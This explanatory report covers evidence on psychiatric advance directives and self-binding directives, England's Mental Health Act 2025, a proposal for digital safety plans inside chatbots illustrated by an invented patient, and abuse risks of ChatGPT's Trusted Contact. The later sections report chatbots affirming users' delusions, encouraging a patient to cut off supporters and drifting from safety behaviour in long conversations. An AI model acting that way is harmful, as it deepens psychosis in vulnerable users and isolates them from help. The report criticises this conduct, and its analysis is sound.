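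That is a large effect, but it comes from 10 people in one group and 21 in the other. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues therefore ran a much bigger trial, CRIMSON, with 569 people in four English NHS trusts. The results, published in 2013, showed almost no benefit for compulsory admissions. Over 18 months, 18% of those offered a plan had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of those given only usual care (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.39). The plans seemed to slightly improve patients' relationships with their clinicians.

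The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 20% of patients without a plan are compulsorily admitted, CRIMSON's confidence interval allows for a rate of about 13% to 26% among patients with one. So the trial makes it unlikely that plans halve compulsory admissions in ordinary services, but it doesn't rule out a reduction of a quarter or a modest increase.

Delivery also differed between the trials. *Advance decision-making in mental health*, a paper on reforming the law in England and Wales, attributes the difference in results mainly to how committed the clinicians were. In the first trial, the facilitator was a senior mental health nurse whom most of the teams already knew, and most clinicians joined in the shared decisions. In CRIMSON, the facilitators were less senior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians took little part.

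*Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* (Henderson, Farrelly and colleagues, 2017) reports that 221 people in CRIMSON completed the planning process, more than three-quarters of those assigned to it. Unfinished plans were therefore not the trial's main problem. But a completed plan does little if the psychiatrist on duty has never read it or sees it as paperwork. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, which describes a Dutch trial, notes that CRIMSON's researchers partly blamed poor implementation at some sites.

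This explanation is plausible, but people proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody randomly assigned patients to enthusiastic and unenthusiastic teams. When a small trial finds a large effect, some of it is often due to luck, which may be enough to explain why a larger trial found less. If the teams' commitment is what matters, a health service can't expect much from handing out a template.

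### Helping patients to complete a directive

Many patients never write a directive unless someone helps them. In 2006 Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues published a trial of 469 people with severe mental illness in North Carolina. They offered some participants a session with a trained facilitator, who went through the choices and helped with the legal form. The others received written information and could look for help themselves. Of those offered a session, 61% completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others.

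Swanson's team later reported that people who completed a directive had about half the odds of a coercive intervention, such as involuntary commitment or police transport, over two years. This finding is much weaker evidence than the completion rates, because people who completed a directive may have been better organized, less ill or on better terms with their clinicians than those who didn't.

The 3% also suggests that few people will sign up for an advance arrangement they have to find and set up alone. Patients who have already been through a crisis have more reason than most to plan for the next one, and even they rarely did so without help.

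### The French trial with peer workers

Professionals aren't always the best people to help a patient plan for a crisis. A patient whose psychiatrist has detained them before may find it hard to tell that psychiatrist, or anyone on the same team, what they want to happen next time. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, therefore used peer workers, who had their own experience of mental distress and psychiatric services and had trained to support others.

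The trial took place at seven mental health facilities in Lyon, Marseille and Paris between January 2019 and June 2021. All 394 participants had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar I disorder, the form of bipolar disorder with full manic episodes. All had been compulsorily admitted in the past year, and a psychiatrist had confirmed that each had capacity to take part.

Everyone in the directive group received a form covering treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. They could meet a peer worker to fill it in, wherever and as often as they liked. The peer worker encouraged them to share the document and could come along when they did. Participants could also name a healthcare agent and give that person a copy, according to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorders*. The comparison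 group heard about directives and could write one, but the researchers didn't introduce them to a peer worker.

Over the following year, 53 of 196 people in the directive group (27.0%) had a compulsory admission, compared with 79 of 198 in the comparison group (39.9%). That is roughly one fewer person with a compulsory admission for every eight offered a directive. The directive group also reported slightly milder symptoms, a greater sense of empowerment and more progress in recovery. Tinland and colleagues took the admissions data from hospital records, so they had it for everyone. About a third of participants missed the final interview, which makes the other findings less reliable.

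The directives themselves probably don't explain the whole effect:

| Stage | Directive group (196 people) | Comparison group (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 107 | 14 |
| Wrote it with a peer worker | 81 | 4 |
| Used it in a crisis within a year | 29 | 5 |
| Clinicians complied with it | 22 | 5 |

At the comparison group's rate, about 78 people in the directive group would have had a compulsory admission, 25 more than actually did. Clinicians complied with only 22 directives, so even if each of those had prevented a compulsory admission, they wouldn't quite account for the difference, unless the researchers missed some cases in which a directive was used.

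Talking to a peer worker may have made people more willing to accept help. Nobody in the trial was blinded, so psychiatrists may also have become more reluctant to detain patients they knew were in the directive group. The comparison group was slightly more ill at the start, although Tinland and colleagues adjusted for this.

The low use may be partly due to how the plans reached the hospital. Participants signed them on paper, and a psychiatrist or the healthcare agent kept them. Staff added a copy to the patient's electronic record only if the patient had such a record and asked them to. In a crisis, the hospital relied on the patient, or a companion or caregiver who knew about the directive, to mention it. A patient having a psychotic episode may well not mention it, which is a good reason to give a copy to someone who will.

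### What the trials add up to

In 2019 Emma Molyneaux and colleagues pooled the five most robust randomized trials available and found that advance plans reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. The later French trial found a 32% reduction. If 20% of patients would otherwise be compulsorily admitted, as in CRIMSON, a 25% reduction prevents compulsory admission for one patient in 20. If 40% would be, as in the French trial, the same reduction prevents it for one in ten.

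The less favorable trials suggest that plans work better when clinicians are involved. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* describes one in which inpatients wrote seven statements about their future treatment without involving the clinicians who would see them after discharge. The Dutch researchers suspect that this made the statements less effective. Tinland and colleagues note that earlier trials had weaker results when researchers or patient advocates, rather than health professionals, helped patients with their plans. The success of the peer workers complicates this, but they did encourage patients to share the directive with a psychiatrist.

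*Zero Tolerance for Coercion* cites another, less encouraging review, by Barbui and colleagues, of six trials of shared decision-making, a broader category that includes crisis plans. That review found only a weak association between shared decision-making and fewer compulsory admissions. Advance plans probably help, but less than the first English trial suggested. They probably help more when someone assists in writing them and the clinicians take them seriously.

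Plans don't seem to keep many people out of hospital. In the French trial, 70 people in the directive group were admitted at least once, compared with 79 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 79 in the comparison group were admitted by force at least once, while 17 of the 70 in the directive group had only voluntary admissions. Tinland and colleagues suggest that plans make people more willing to accept admission in a crisis, which is a worthwhile benefit given the harm that involuntary admission can do.

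These results can't show whether self-binding directives work. Someone who writes one may be asking for compulsory admission earlier than the law would otherwise allow, so a successful directive could increase compulsory admissions. A fair trial would have to examine what early admission prevented, such as debts, a lost job, an injury or a suicide attempt. It would also have to ask the people who wrote the directives, after they recovered, whether they were glad that others had followed their instructions.

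### What people with bipolar disorder think of binding themselves

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the first large survey of patients' views on these directives. The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to about 20,000 people on its mailing list in 2017. Participants read that some people think it is a good idea to state in their advance care plan that they want it respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77%) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

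Gergel and colleagues then asked respondents for their reasons and received 565 usable answers, 82% of them from supporters. Of the supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change that in effect makes them a different person. One, who wanted staff to have permission to detain them, wrote that "it gives back the power to me". Only 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment sooner, and eight people specifically mentioned preventing suicide.

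Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 (40%) argued that their thinking when ill is still valid, and the same number objected on grounds such as human rights, self-respect or freedom. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another said they enjoyed being manic and got a lot done then, and did far more damage when depressed, but expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both. About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as changing their mind and forgetting to update the document. A few feared that an old plan would stop doctors from giving the right treatment.

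Many supporters of self-binding directives had some experience of what they were endorsing. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 63% had been in a psychiatric hospital and 36% had been detained, compared with 57% and 25% of opponents. If detention turned most people against these directives, one would expect it to be more common among opponents.

The survey has serious limits, though. Its response rate was below 6%, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated. People who liked the idea of planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question began with the opinion that self-binding statements are a good idea, which may have led people to agree. It also didn't mention force, so people may have wanted their plan respected without picturing a nurse injecting them while they shouted no. The 77% figure is good evidence that many patients want the option,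 but not a reliable estimate of how many would sign a self-binding statement.

### Whether the well self may overrule the ill self

Surveys of people who are well can't settle the moral question, because they leave out the views people hold when they are unwell. One respondent who supported self-binding admitted holding very different views when last detained.

Defenders argue that a self-binding directive is an exercise of autonomy. A woman who has had four manic episodes may know that in the fifth she will sleep three hours a night, empty her savings account and insist that she has never felt better. She considers this a disaster when she is well, and would do so again after the episode. Honoring her refusal of treatment during the episode would favor a few weeks over the rest of her life. Leaving her alone might not keep her free either, because if she becomes dangerous enough, the state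 may detain her later without regard to her wishes.

The most direct objection to enforcing an advance directive over a patient's later refusal is that the patient is the one who will undergo the treatment. People are normally free to change their minds. A patient who signs a consent form on Monday can still refuse the operation on Tuesday, and on this view psychiatric patients should have the same freedom.

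The usual reply is that the surgical patient still has capacity on Tuesday, whereas a self-binding directive should apply only once its author has lost capacity. Most respondents in the survey seemed to assume the same. But this restriction makes the directive less useful, because its main attraction is that others can step in early. A person in the first days of mania may still be able to explain clearly why they don't want treatment. If clinicians have to wait until the person has clearly lost capacity, the person may already have spent their money.

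Some writers have therefore proposed other triggers, which Gergel and colleagues summarize. The most controversial proposal would have clinicians follow the directive whether or not the person who wrote it still has capacity. Other proposals would apply the directive when the risk is high enough, give priority to the person's long-term values, or treat capacity as a matter of degree. Each would allow earlier treatment but would sometimes overrule someone who can still decide.

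Gergel and colleagues think this worry is exaggerated, because many respondents described losing their judgment as a sharp change. This is only partly reassuring, since people were mostly looking back at severe episodes, and a change that seems sharp in hindsight may not be obvious to a doctor at the time. One ambivalent respondent had been fully able to make decisions during some periods of illness but not during others.

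The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment altogether. It regards mental capacity as a "highly controversial" concept that depends on social and political context, and considers it discriminatory to deny people legal control over their lives because they do badly on a test of it. The Committee also supports the right to plan ahead, but Gergel and colleagues reply that advance directives have no legal foundation without some idea of lost capacity, because it would be unclear when the earlier wish should override the present one.

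In its General Comment No. 1, the committee recommends that authors decide for themselves when a directive takes effect and write this into the text. An author could choose their own relapse signature, such as three nights without sleep followed by a plan to quit their job. This seems a good way to make a directive more precise, and it spares the author a general judgment about their mind. It doesn't resolve the hardest case, in which the author insists that they slept well or that they no longer want the directive.

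A patient may also sign under pressure, because a relative won't let them come home otherwise or because they hope that cooperating will get them discharged. Only four survey respondents raised undue influence, and Gergel and colleagues suspect that outsiders overestimate how vulnerable patients are. But the survey didn't ask about pressure directly, and people under someone else's control may be the least likely to answer. One opponent wrote that "my family are very controlling" and feared being committed to the arrangement forever.

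An independent witness, a private conversation and an expiry date would all reduce this risk. But safeguards can also be unfair. In Louisiana, a clinician has to certify that a person writing a psychiatric directive has capacity, but this isn't required for directives about physical illness. Swanson's completion rates suggest that heavy formalities would also discourage people from writing directives.

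The case for following a directive over a person's current wishes is strongest when they have lived through a similar episode, wrote the directive recently and freely, and now clearly lack capacity. If they still have capacity, their refusal should normally override the directive, even if they are becoming ill and will probably regret it. The case also depends on what the directive authorizes. Telling a friend is a far smaller imposition than a forced injection, although the disclosure can't be undone.

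### England's Mental Health Act 2025

The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), which received Royal Assent in December 2025, creates "advance choice documents" for England and Wales. In these, people with capacity can write down their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or inpatient treatment, for use if they later lack the capacity to decide.

Health bodies will have to make information about the documents available and help people create them, including by arranging conversations with suitably qualified staff. This duty fits the evidence that help matters. The bodies must also bear in mind that the documents are especially useful in the 12 months after someone leaves a psychiatric hospital. But each body only has to make the arrangements "it considers appropriate", and only for the people it considers appropriate, so the quality of help could vary widely between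 areas.

The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) reports that patients won't have a statutory right to a document, although a parliamentary committee had recommended that right. Clinicians will have to consider what a patient has written, but the documents aren't self-binding directives.

The Act also lets patients choose a "nominated person". At present that role goes to the "nearest relative", identified from a fixed list set by law, so an estranged father may have a say in a patient's detention. A nominated person will have much more power than a trusted contact. Before applying to admit a patient for compulsory treatment, a mental health professional will have to consult the nominated person, unless this is impracticable or would cause unreasonable delay. If the nominated person objects, the application will be able to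 go ahead only if the professional certifies that the patient would otherwise be likely to act dangerously toward themselves or others. The nominated person will also be able to order the patient's discharge, though clinicians will be able to block this on similar grounds.

Because the role carries so much power, appointing someone takes more than ticking a box. The patient signs the appointment in front of a health or care professional or an independent advocate. This witness must state in writing that they have no reason to think that the patient lacks capacity, that anyone has used fraud or "undue pressure", or that the nominated person is unsuitable. The nominated person must also agree in writing.

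The procedure for ending the appointment is similar. The patient signs a notice, and a witness again confirms that they have no reason to doubt the patient's capacity or suspect pressure. So a patient who is becoming manic but still has capacity can remove the person they chose, while one who has clearly lost capacity cannot. Parliament has in effect bound patients to the appointment once they lose capacity, but not to their treatment preferences.

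For the same reason, a patient may also be unable to remove a nominated person who has turned out to be harmful. The Act therefore lets the patient, a mental health professional or anyone concerned for the patient's welfare ask a county court to end the appointment, for example because the nominated person is unsuitable. If a patient lacks capacity and never chose anyone, a mental health professional can appoint someone, usually after taking the patient's past and present wishes into account.

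None of this seems to have come into force by early December 2026. The changes that took effect in February 2026 mainly concerned prisoners and patients living in the community under conditions. In July, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gave no timetable for the rest. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that the first commencement regulations covered only private care providers' human rights duties and a review of how hospitals report admissions of children. The Royal College of Psychiatrists warns that introducing the whole Act may take ten years.

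The government first has to revise the code of practice that guides staff. In April 2026 the health minister, Zubir Ahmed, promised a public consultation on the code in early 2027 and invited groups that work on violence against women and girls to respond (Parallel Parliament, *Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). Those groups may well point out that the Act doesn't require the witness to see the patient alone, so a patient could sign the appointment with a controlling partner sitting beside them. Ministers could use the code to close that gap.

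## The proposal for digital safety plans in chatbots

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues propose putting part of a patient's crisis plan into the chatbot they use. A plan in a hospital file is little help to someone who is becoming manic and talking to a chatbot at 3am. The patient and their clinical team would write a "digital safety plan" together while the patient is well. It would set out how the patient's chats might change early in a relapse and how the chatbot should respond. Morrin and colleagues posted the idea as a preprint in July 2025 and published a version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026.

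### The four parts

The plan starts with personalized instructions that the patient writes, ideally with a clinician. According to *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025), the instructions might list the themes of earlier delusions and the patient's early changes in thinking, mood and behavior. They would also give "permission for the AI to gently intervene if these patterns re-emerge".

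Reflective check-ins are presumably short questions that help users notice a change in themselves, such as how they have been sleeping or how sure they are of a new idea.

A digital advance statement records the patient's wishes for a later episode. It could include a message from the patient to their future self, which the chatbot shows when they seem to be losing touch with reality. Sapatkin compares this to the notes that some people with early dementia write to themselves.

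Escalation safeguards apply when a gentle intervention isn't enough. Before developers deploy chatbots widely, Morrin and colleagues want them to build escalation protocols, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and software that recognizes psychotic content.

"Escalation" could mean a helpline number, a call to a clinician or an alert to a friend. Morrin and colleagues don't specify which in their abstracts, and the interventions Sapatkin describes all involve only the chatbot and the user. A separate 2026 article, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, recommends involving families and carers in safety planning and teaching them the early signs, but this advice is for clinics. Alerting a trusted contact would fit the King's College proposal but would be an addition to it.

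Some people would rather contact a friend themselves than have a chatbot do it. In interviews for *Key Decision Points for Personalization and Customization in Self-Guided Digital Suicide Prevention*, participants wanted a tool to help them judge when to reach out to someone, and one imagined the tool prompting them to contact a friend. A plan could start with such a prompt and alert the friend only if the user doesn't act on it.

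### What the proposal rests on

The preprint drew on 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, and the *Lancet Psychiatry* version used 20 media reports. Sim says in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* that no clinical case reports had been published when Morrin started. Augustin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the proposal, acknowledge that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or follow-up. The cases are good evidence that something can go badly wrong, but they can't show that a digital safety plan would help, because nobody tested one.

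Morrin and colleagues call for urgent trials, designed with patients and clinicians. Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that people with experience of severe mental illness still seemed to be missing from AI companies' safety work. No one appears to have published a pilot of the full proposal by early December 2026.

The closest research gives reasons for caution. According to *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life*, observational studies have reported predicting new episodes of bipolar disorder with over 95% accuracy, but every randomized trial that used data from phones and similar devices to predict and prevent episodes has failed. A digital safety plan might do better because it uses warning signs the patient chose and asks the patient about them directly, but no one has tested this yet.

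Any pilot would also have to last long enough to include a useful number of episodes. According to the same article, observational studies of emerging bipolar episodes most commonly ran for 12 weeks. If 100 participants each had an episode about once every two years, only about 12 episodes would occur during a 12-week pilot, compared with about 50 in a full year.

### An invented example

Ruth, a fictional 38-year-old music teacher, has bipolar disorder and has been in hospital with mania twice. In March, while she is well, she writes a plan with her nurse. Her friend Colin agrees to be her trusted contact and keeps a paper copy.

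| Part of the plan | What Ruth writes |
|---|---|
| Early signs | Under five hours' sleep two nights running without feeling tired. Plans to quit teaching, or a belief that I have a mission. |
| Check-in | When I first write each day, ask how long I slept. |
| First response | Stop praising my ideas. Don't help me resign or borrow money. Suggest that I cancel my evening plans and ring Colin or my nurse. |
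| Message to myself | "You have felt this brilliant twice before. Both times you ended up in hospital and in debt. Ring Colin before you send anything." |
| When to tell Colin | When both signs are present on the same day and a trained reviewer agrees. Warn me first, and give me until 6pm to ring him myself. |
| What Colin may learn | That my early signs seem to be back, and how much I have slept. Nothing I wrote, and none of my ideas. |
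| If I delete the plan | Delete it immediately, and tell Colin only that it has ended. |

In October she starts sleeping badly.

| Day | Hours slept | What Ruth writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6 | Questions about lesson plans | The assistant asks about her sleep and does nothing more. |
| Tuesday | 6 | A request for a speech by a teacher "chosen to save music" | The assistant asks if this is one of her signs. Ruth explains that it is a joke for a colleague's retirement party. |
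| Wednesday | 4½ | "I feel fantastic" | The assistant suggests cancelling that evening's choir rehearsal. She goes anyway. |
| Thursday | 4 | At 3am, a request for a resignation letter | The assistant declines and shows her the message to herself. She replies that the letter is for the party too. |
| Friday | 3 | The speech was a calling, and children all over the country are waiting for her | The assistant warns her that it will tell Colin at 6pm. A reviewer agrees that both signs are present, and Colin gets the alert. |
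| Saturday | 5 | Angry messages about Colin | Colin and Ruth ring the crisis team together. |
| Sunday | 5 | Nothing | She deletes the plan. Colin gets a short notice. |

Tuesday's request was a false alarm. It briefly irritated Ruth, and Colin never heard about it. But it gave her a believable excuse on Thursday, when both signs were really present, which delayed the alert by a day. The plan could have let an explanation cancel one sign only once a week, but that limit would have caused problems if she had been writing a longer comedy.

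When Colin rings on Friday evening, he asks Ruth about her sleep and doesn't argue about the children. This follows Morrin's advice in Scientific American not to endorse a person's delusions, and not to challenge them directly because that can make the person defensive. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact would not have alerted Colin, because Ruth never mentioned suicide.

Requiring both signs greatly reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose that in a week when Ruth is well, she has a 5% chance of having two short nights and a 4% chance of writing something that looks like a mission. If either sign were enough to alert Colin, he would get four or five false alerts a year. If both were required, and they occurred independently, he would get about one every ten years.

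The stricter rule also misses more real episodes. If each sign appears independently in 80% of episodes, a rule that requires either sign would catch 96% of them, and a rule that requires both would catch 64%. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, since lack of sleep and grand ideas tend to occur together in mania. They may also occur together during a hectic school term, in which case the stricter rule would send more than one false alert in ten years.

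Ruth could try some of this today, because assistants such as ChatGPT let users save standing instructions. But she would have to trust the assistant to follow them, and nobody would tell Colin.

### Instructions that fade

Ruth might write hundreds of messages in a single night, and chatbots can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged this problem in its own safeguards. It also describes an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up to 40 turns long. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable.

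Newer research suggests this problem is solvable. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) examined how a long conversation history changes chatbots' replies to delusions. Some models treated the user's earlier statements as an established worldview. Safer models often used their rapport with the user to help, and admitted their earlier mistakes so that a change of tone wouldn't seem like a betrayal.

The best solution is to keep the plan outside the conversation. A separate program could store it, ask the check-in questions, count the warning signs and repeat the chatbot's instructions before every reply. Even if Ruth talked the chatbot into sharing her excitement, the rule about Colin would stay the same. The company should test this over hundreds of messages, since a plan that works for 40 turns may fail later in a long conversation.

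The check-ins also need fixed wording, because a chatbot that tends to tell users what they want to hear can turn a check-in into reassurance. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply to a patient who asked what mania was. It told him that mania usually comes with a loss of insight, but that he was "checking in, wanting care". The chatbot treated his question as a sign that he was well. If Ruth reports three hours' sleep, the program should record three hours, however calmly she discusses it.

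A chatbot could also undermine Ruth's trust in Colin. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder whose chatbot encouraged them to cut off people who were helping. They later went into hospital with psychosis. Ruth's instructions could tell the assistant never to speculate about Colin's motives. That wouldn't be enough if Colin did mistreat her, so she also needs a way to replace him without having to persuade the assistant.

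### Switching assistants or deleting the plan

If Ruth finds the check-ins annoying, she can open another chatbot that doesn't have her plan. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues warn that too many interruptions could drive users away.

Software can't fully solve this. Companies could share plans with each other, but then each would have Ruth's psychiatric history. It would be better to make sure the plan also works without the assistant. Colin and the nurse have copies, and Colin can act on what he notices himself, such as a 4am text message. Ruth could also ask the company to tell him if she hasn't used the assistant for a week, though often she would just be on holiday.

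Deleting the plan is harder to deal with. As with other advance directives, Ruth should be able to revoke it while she has decision-making capacity, but a chatbot company can't assess whether she does. A reasonable compromise is to delete the plan immediately and notify Colin. He learns very little from the notice, and it is useful only because he has read the plan and they discussed in March that she might delete it when she is becoming ill.

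### A company that holds a diagnosis

Ruth's plan would give a technology company an unusually clear record of her illness. Her employer, an insurer or an angry former partner might want to see it, and the company could leak it by accident.

The plan doesn't need to include the word "bipolar". The company could store the plan on Ruth's phone, apart from her chats, and promise not to use it for training or advertising. These measures would reduce the risk, but anyone who read about two short nights followed by a mission could still guess the diagnosis. Reviewers would also need to see some of her messages.

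A participant in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of how people with mental health conditions use chatbots, liked being remembered by a chatbot but wanted "to choose what it keeps". Ruth should be able to read, correct and delete each line of the plan. Some people will still decide that the privacy risk is too great, and they can get much of the benefit by keeping a paper plan with a friend.

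### No clinician on duty

The reviewer who reads Ruth's messages on Friday is not her psychiatrist and can't examine her or change her medication. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small pilot in which a clinician reviewed every automated safety alert. About 8% of participants triggered at least one, and none needed a phone call. This workload seems manageable, but the study excluded people with suicidal thinking, and people who have had mania would probably trigger more alerts.

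Ruth's two-sign rule would keep the number of reviews down. At the invented rates above, about 8,800 out of 100,000 people like her would show at least one false sign in a given week. The assistant could handle nearly all of these cases by asking the user a question. Only about 200 would involve both signs and reach a reviewer.

She still needs someone to treat her. The best available option is for Colin and Ruth to call a service that already does, and for the reviewer only to confirm that the signs match the plan. The plan should include that service's number and opening hours, and a different number for nights. In an area with no crisis team, Colin may have nobody to ring except an ambulance, however good the chatbot is.

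A clinician matters even more when the patient writes the plan. Young adults interviewed for *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* found suicide safety plans useful if they had made them with a supportive therapist. Those without one had plans that didn't help when needed. They also doubted that an automated tool could help them write a personal plan. A company that replaced Ruth's nurse with a setup screen would save money, but it might lose most of the benefit.

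### Agreed limits on chatbot access

Shah and Morrin describe a blunter approach, keeping the patient away from the chatbot during the acute illness. Their patient was a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, he slept about five hours in six nights and had long conversations with GPT-4o, which told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, partly on a chatbot's advice. Doctors judged that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him.

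The patient's family restricted his access to his laptop, and the hospital's care plan specified "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin acknowledge that these restrictions limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered the restrictions proportionate because he lacked capacity to decide whether to use the chatbot, and because the restrictions were temporary, targeted and regularly reviewed. He agreed to them only later, at home, when he could see that the chatbot had amplified his ideas.

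He recovered, but it isn't clear that the limit helped. He had also stopped taking the drugs that probably caused the episode, and he had received medication, sleep treatment and therapy. He later wrote that he had "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors", so it's plausible that time away from the chatbot made him more willing to listen to them. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) became psychotic again after she went back to ChatGPT, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication.

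*Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) argues that restrictions are unlikely to be effective or proportionate, given how many people use chatbots. This is a good argument against keeping everyone with a diagnosis off them, but it is less convincing against a limit of a few weeks that one patient has agreed to, especially if the patient can still use a chatbot for practical tasks, as the 19-year-old with "Noah" did under supervision.

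A sudden cut-off could also do harm. *Lost in Delusion* describes a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who became infatuated with a chatbot persona called Juliette. He came to believe that the company had killed her, and he assaulted his father. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues compare abruptly ending a difficult conversation to a therapist walking out of the room. A patient who is attached to a chatbot should know in advance when the limit will start, how long it will last and whom they can talk to instead.

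A digital safety plan depends on the patient continuing to use the assistant, while an access limit takes the assistant away, so the two suit different stages of an episode. When Ruth rewrites her plan after she recovers, she could keep the check-ins for the early days of an episode, when nobody else may have noticed a change. Once the crisis team is seeing her, the assistant could help only with timetables and recipes until she and her nurse agree to lift the limit.

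## Coercive control and other cases where the contact is a danger

Ruth's plan depends on Colin wanting her to get well. A partner who checks her phone, controls her money and decides who she can see could do a lot of harm with the same alert.

About one in four women who have ever had a partner have experienced violence from one, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to coercive control. Men experience it too. Abusive partners now do much of their monitoring and rule-setting through phones and online accounts. The paper describes a hypothetical woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times. She gives up arguing and asks an AI assistant to draft an apology for having refused. If her partner demanded to be her trusted contact, she might find that even harder to refuse, because it would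 sound like concern for her safety.

### How a partner could misuse the feature

Nobody appears to have documented anyone abusing a chatbot's trusted-contact feature, but this is only slightly reassuring. ChatGPT's version launched in May 2026, OpenAI hasn't published how many people use it, and a woman whose partner reads her messages is unlikely to complain. For now, the risks have to be inferred from how the feature works and what abusers do with other technology.

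A partner could insist that a woman enrol and name him as her contact, perhaps after a suicide attempt, when refusing would look unreasonable. If he knows her passcode, he could enrol her himself and accept the invitation on his own phone. The setup asks only for a name, an email address and a ticked box. He could also give her sister's name with an email address he controls, so that she believes her sister is the contact. OpenAI describes no check that the user is acting freely or that the person who accepts is the one the user intended.

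A controlling partner can learn a lot from an alert, even though it contains no transcript. He learns that she recently talked about suicide with a chatbot instead of him, and that a trained reviewer took it seriously. If he can open her phone, the alert also gives him a reason to read her chats. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI’s Next Safety Test*, points out that when someone asks a chatbot how to leave safely, the exchange may be saved in a sidebar that anyone sharing the device can see. The alert could therefore lead him to her plan to leave, and leaving is often the most dangerous time in an abusive relationship.

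He could punish her for confiding in someone else, or take away her phone "for her own safety". He could tell her friends that she is unstable and should be left alone. In a custody dispute, he could show the court the message as proof that she is an unfit mother, and it would look impartial because it came from a company. OpenAI's warning that the system may have misread the conversation would help her a little, if people read it. He could also call the police, as OpenAI advises contacts to do in an emergency, and she might end up in hospital against her will while he appears caring.

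The user can also be the abuser. Threatening suicide if a partner leaves is a well-known way of controlling them, and an abusive man could name his partner as the contact. If he then talked about suicide to ChatGPT, OpenAI might send her a message asking her to get in touch with him. Even the invitation to be his contact could be harassment, because it gives his name and email address and may reach an ex-partner who has blocked him. She can decline, but OpenAI will then tell him he needs to choose someone else.

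In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that she was in "immediate danger" from an ex-boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ordered that it stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The case didn't involve Trusted Contact.

### How often abuse and suicide risk occur together

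This problem matters because partner abuse is common among people at risk of suicide. In 2022 Sally McManus and colleagues published an analysis of a 2014 survey of 7,058 adults in England. Of those who had attempted suicide in the past year, about half had experienced violence or abuse from a partner at some time, and 23% had in the past year. People with any history of partner abuse had 2.8 times the odds of a recent suicide attempt, after adjusting for demographic and economic differences and other adversities.

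The survey can't establish that the abuse caused the attempts, and the 23% is imprecise because few people in a general survey have attempted suicide within the past year. But it suggests that many users of an alert system for suicidal people will have abusive partners. Nobody has measured how many of that 23% would name the abuser as their contact. If it were one in five, which is a guess, about 5% of correct alerts would go to someone who had recently abused the user.

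There is better evidence that abusers use whatever technology is available. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, cite studies in which more than 85% of American domestic violence practitioners had worked with clients who had been abused through technology. This is a share of practitioners, not of survivors, and a practitioner with only one such client counts towards it. The paper also lists 28 means of abuse drawn from earlier research, including shared phone plans, location trackers, hidden cameras and smart home devices. Many of these are ordinary products with legitimate uses, as a trusted contact feature would be.

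Prakash and colleagues also tested how well chatbots advise people in this situation, putting 193 questions about technology-facilitated abuse to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% left out critical safety warnings. In some cases, a chatbot recommended a VPN to someone worried about spyware, which wouldn't help. When 114 survivors reviewed answers, some objected that the answers didn't address whether following the advice might make the abuser more dangerous.

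Newer models may do better, and a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions has an advantage over one that must answer a single question. Still, the missing warnings matter here, because if a woman asks ChatGPT how to remove her trusted contact, it should first tell her that the contact will get a notice.

### What domestic violence organisations advise

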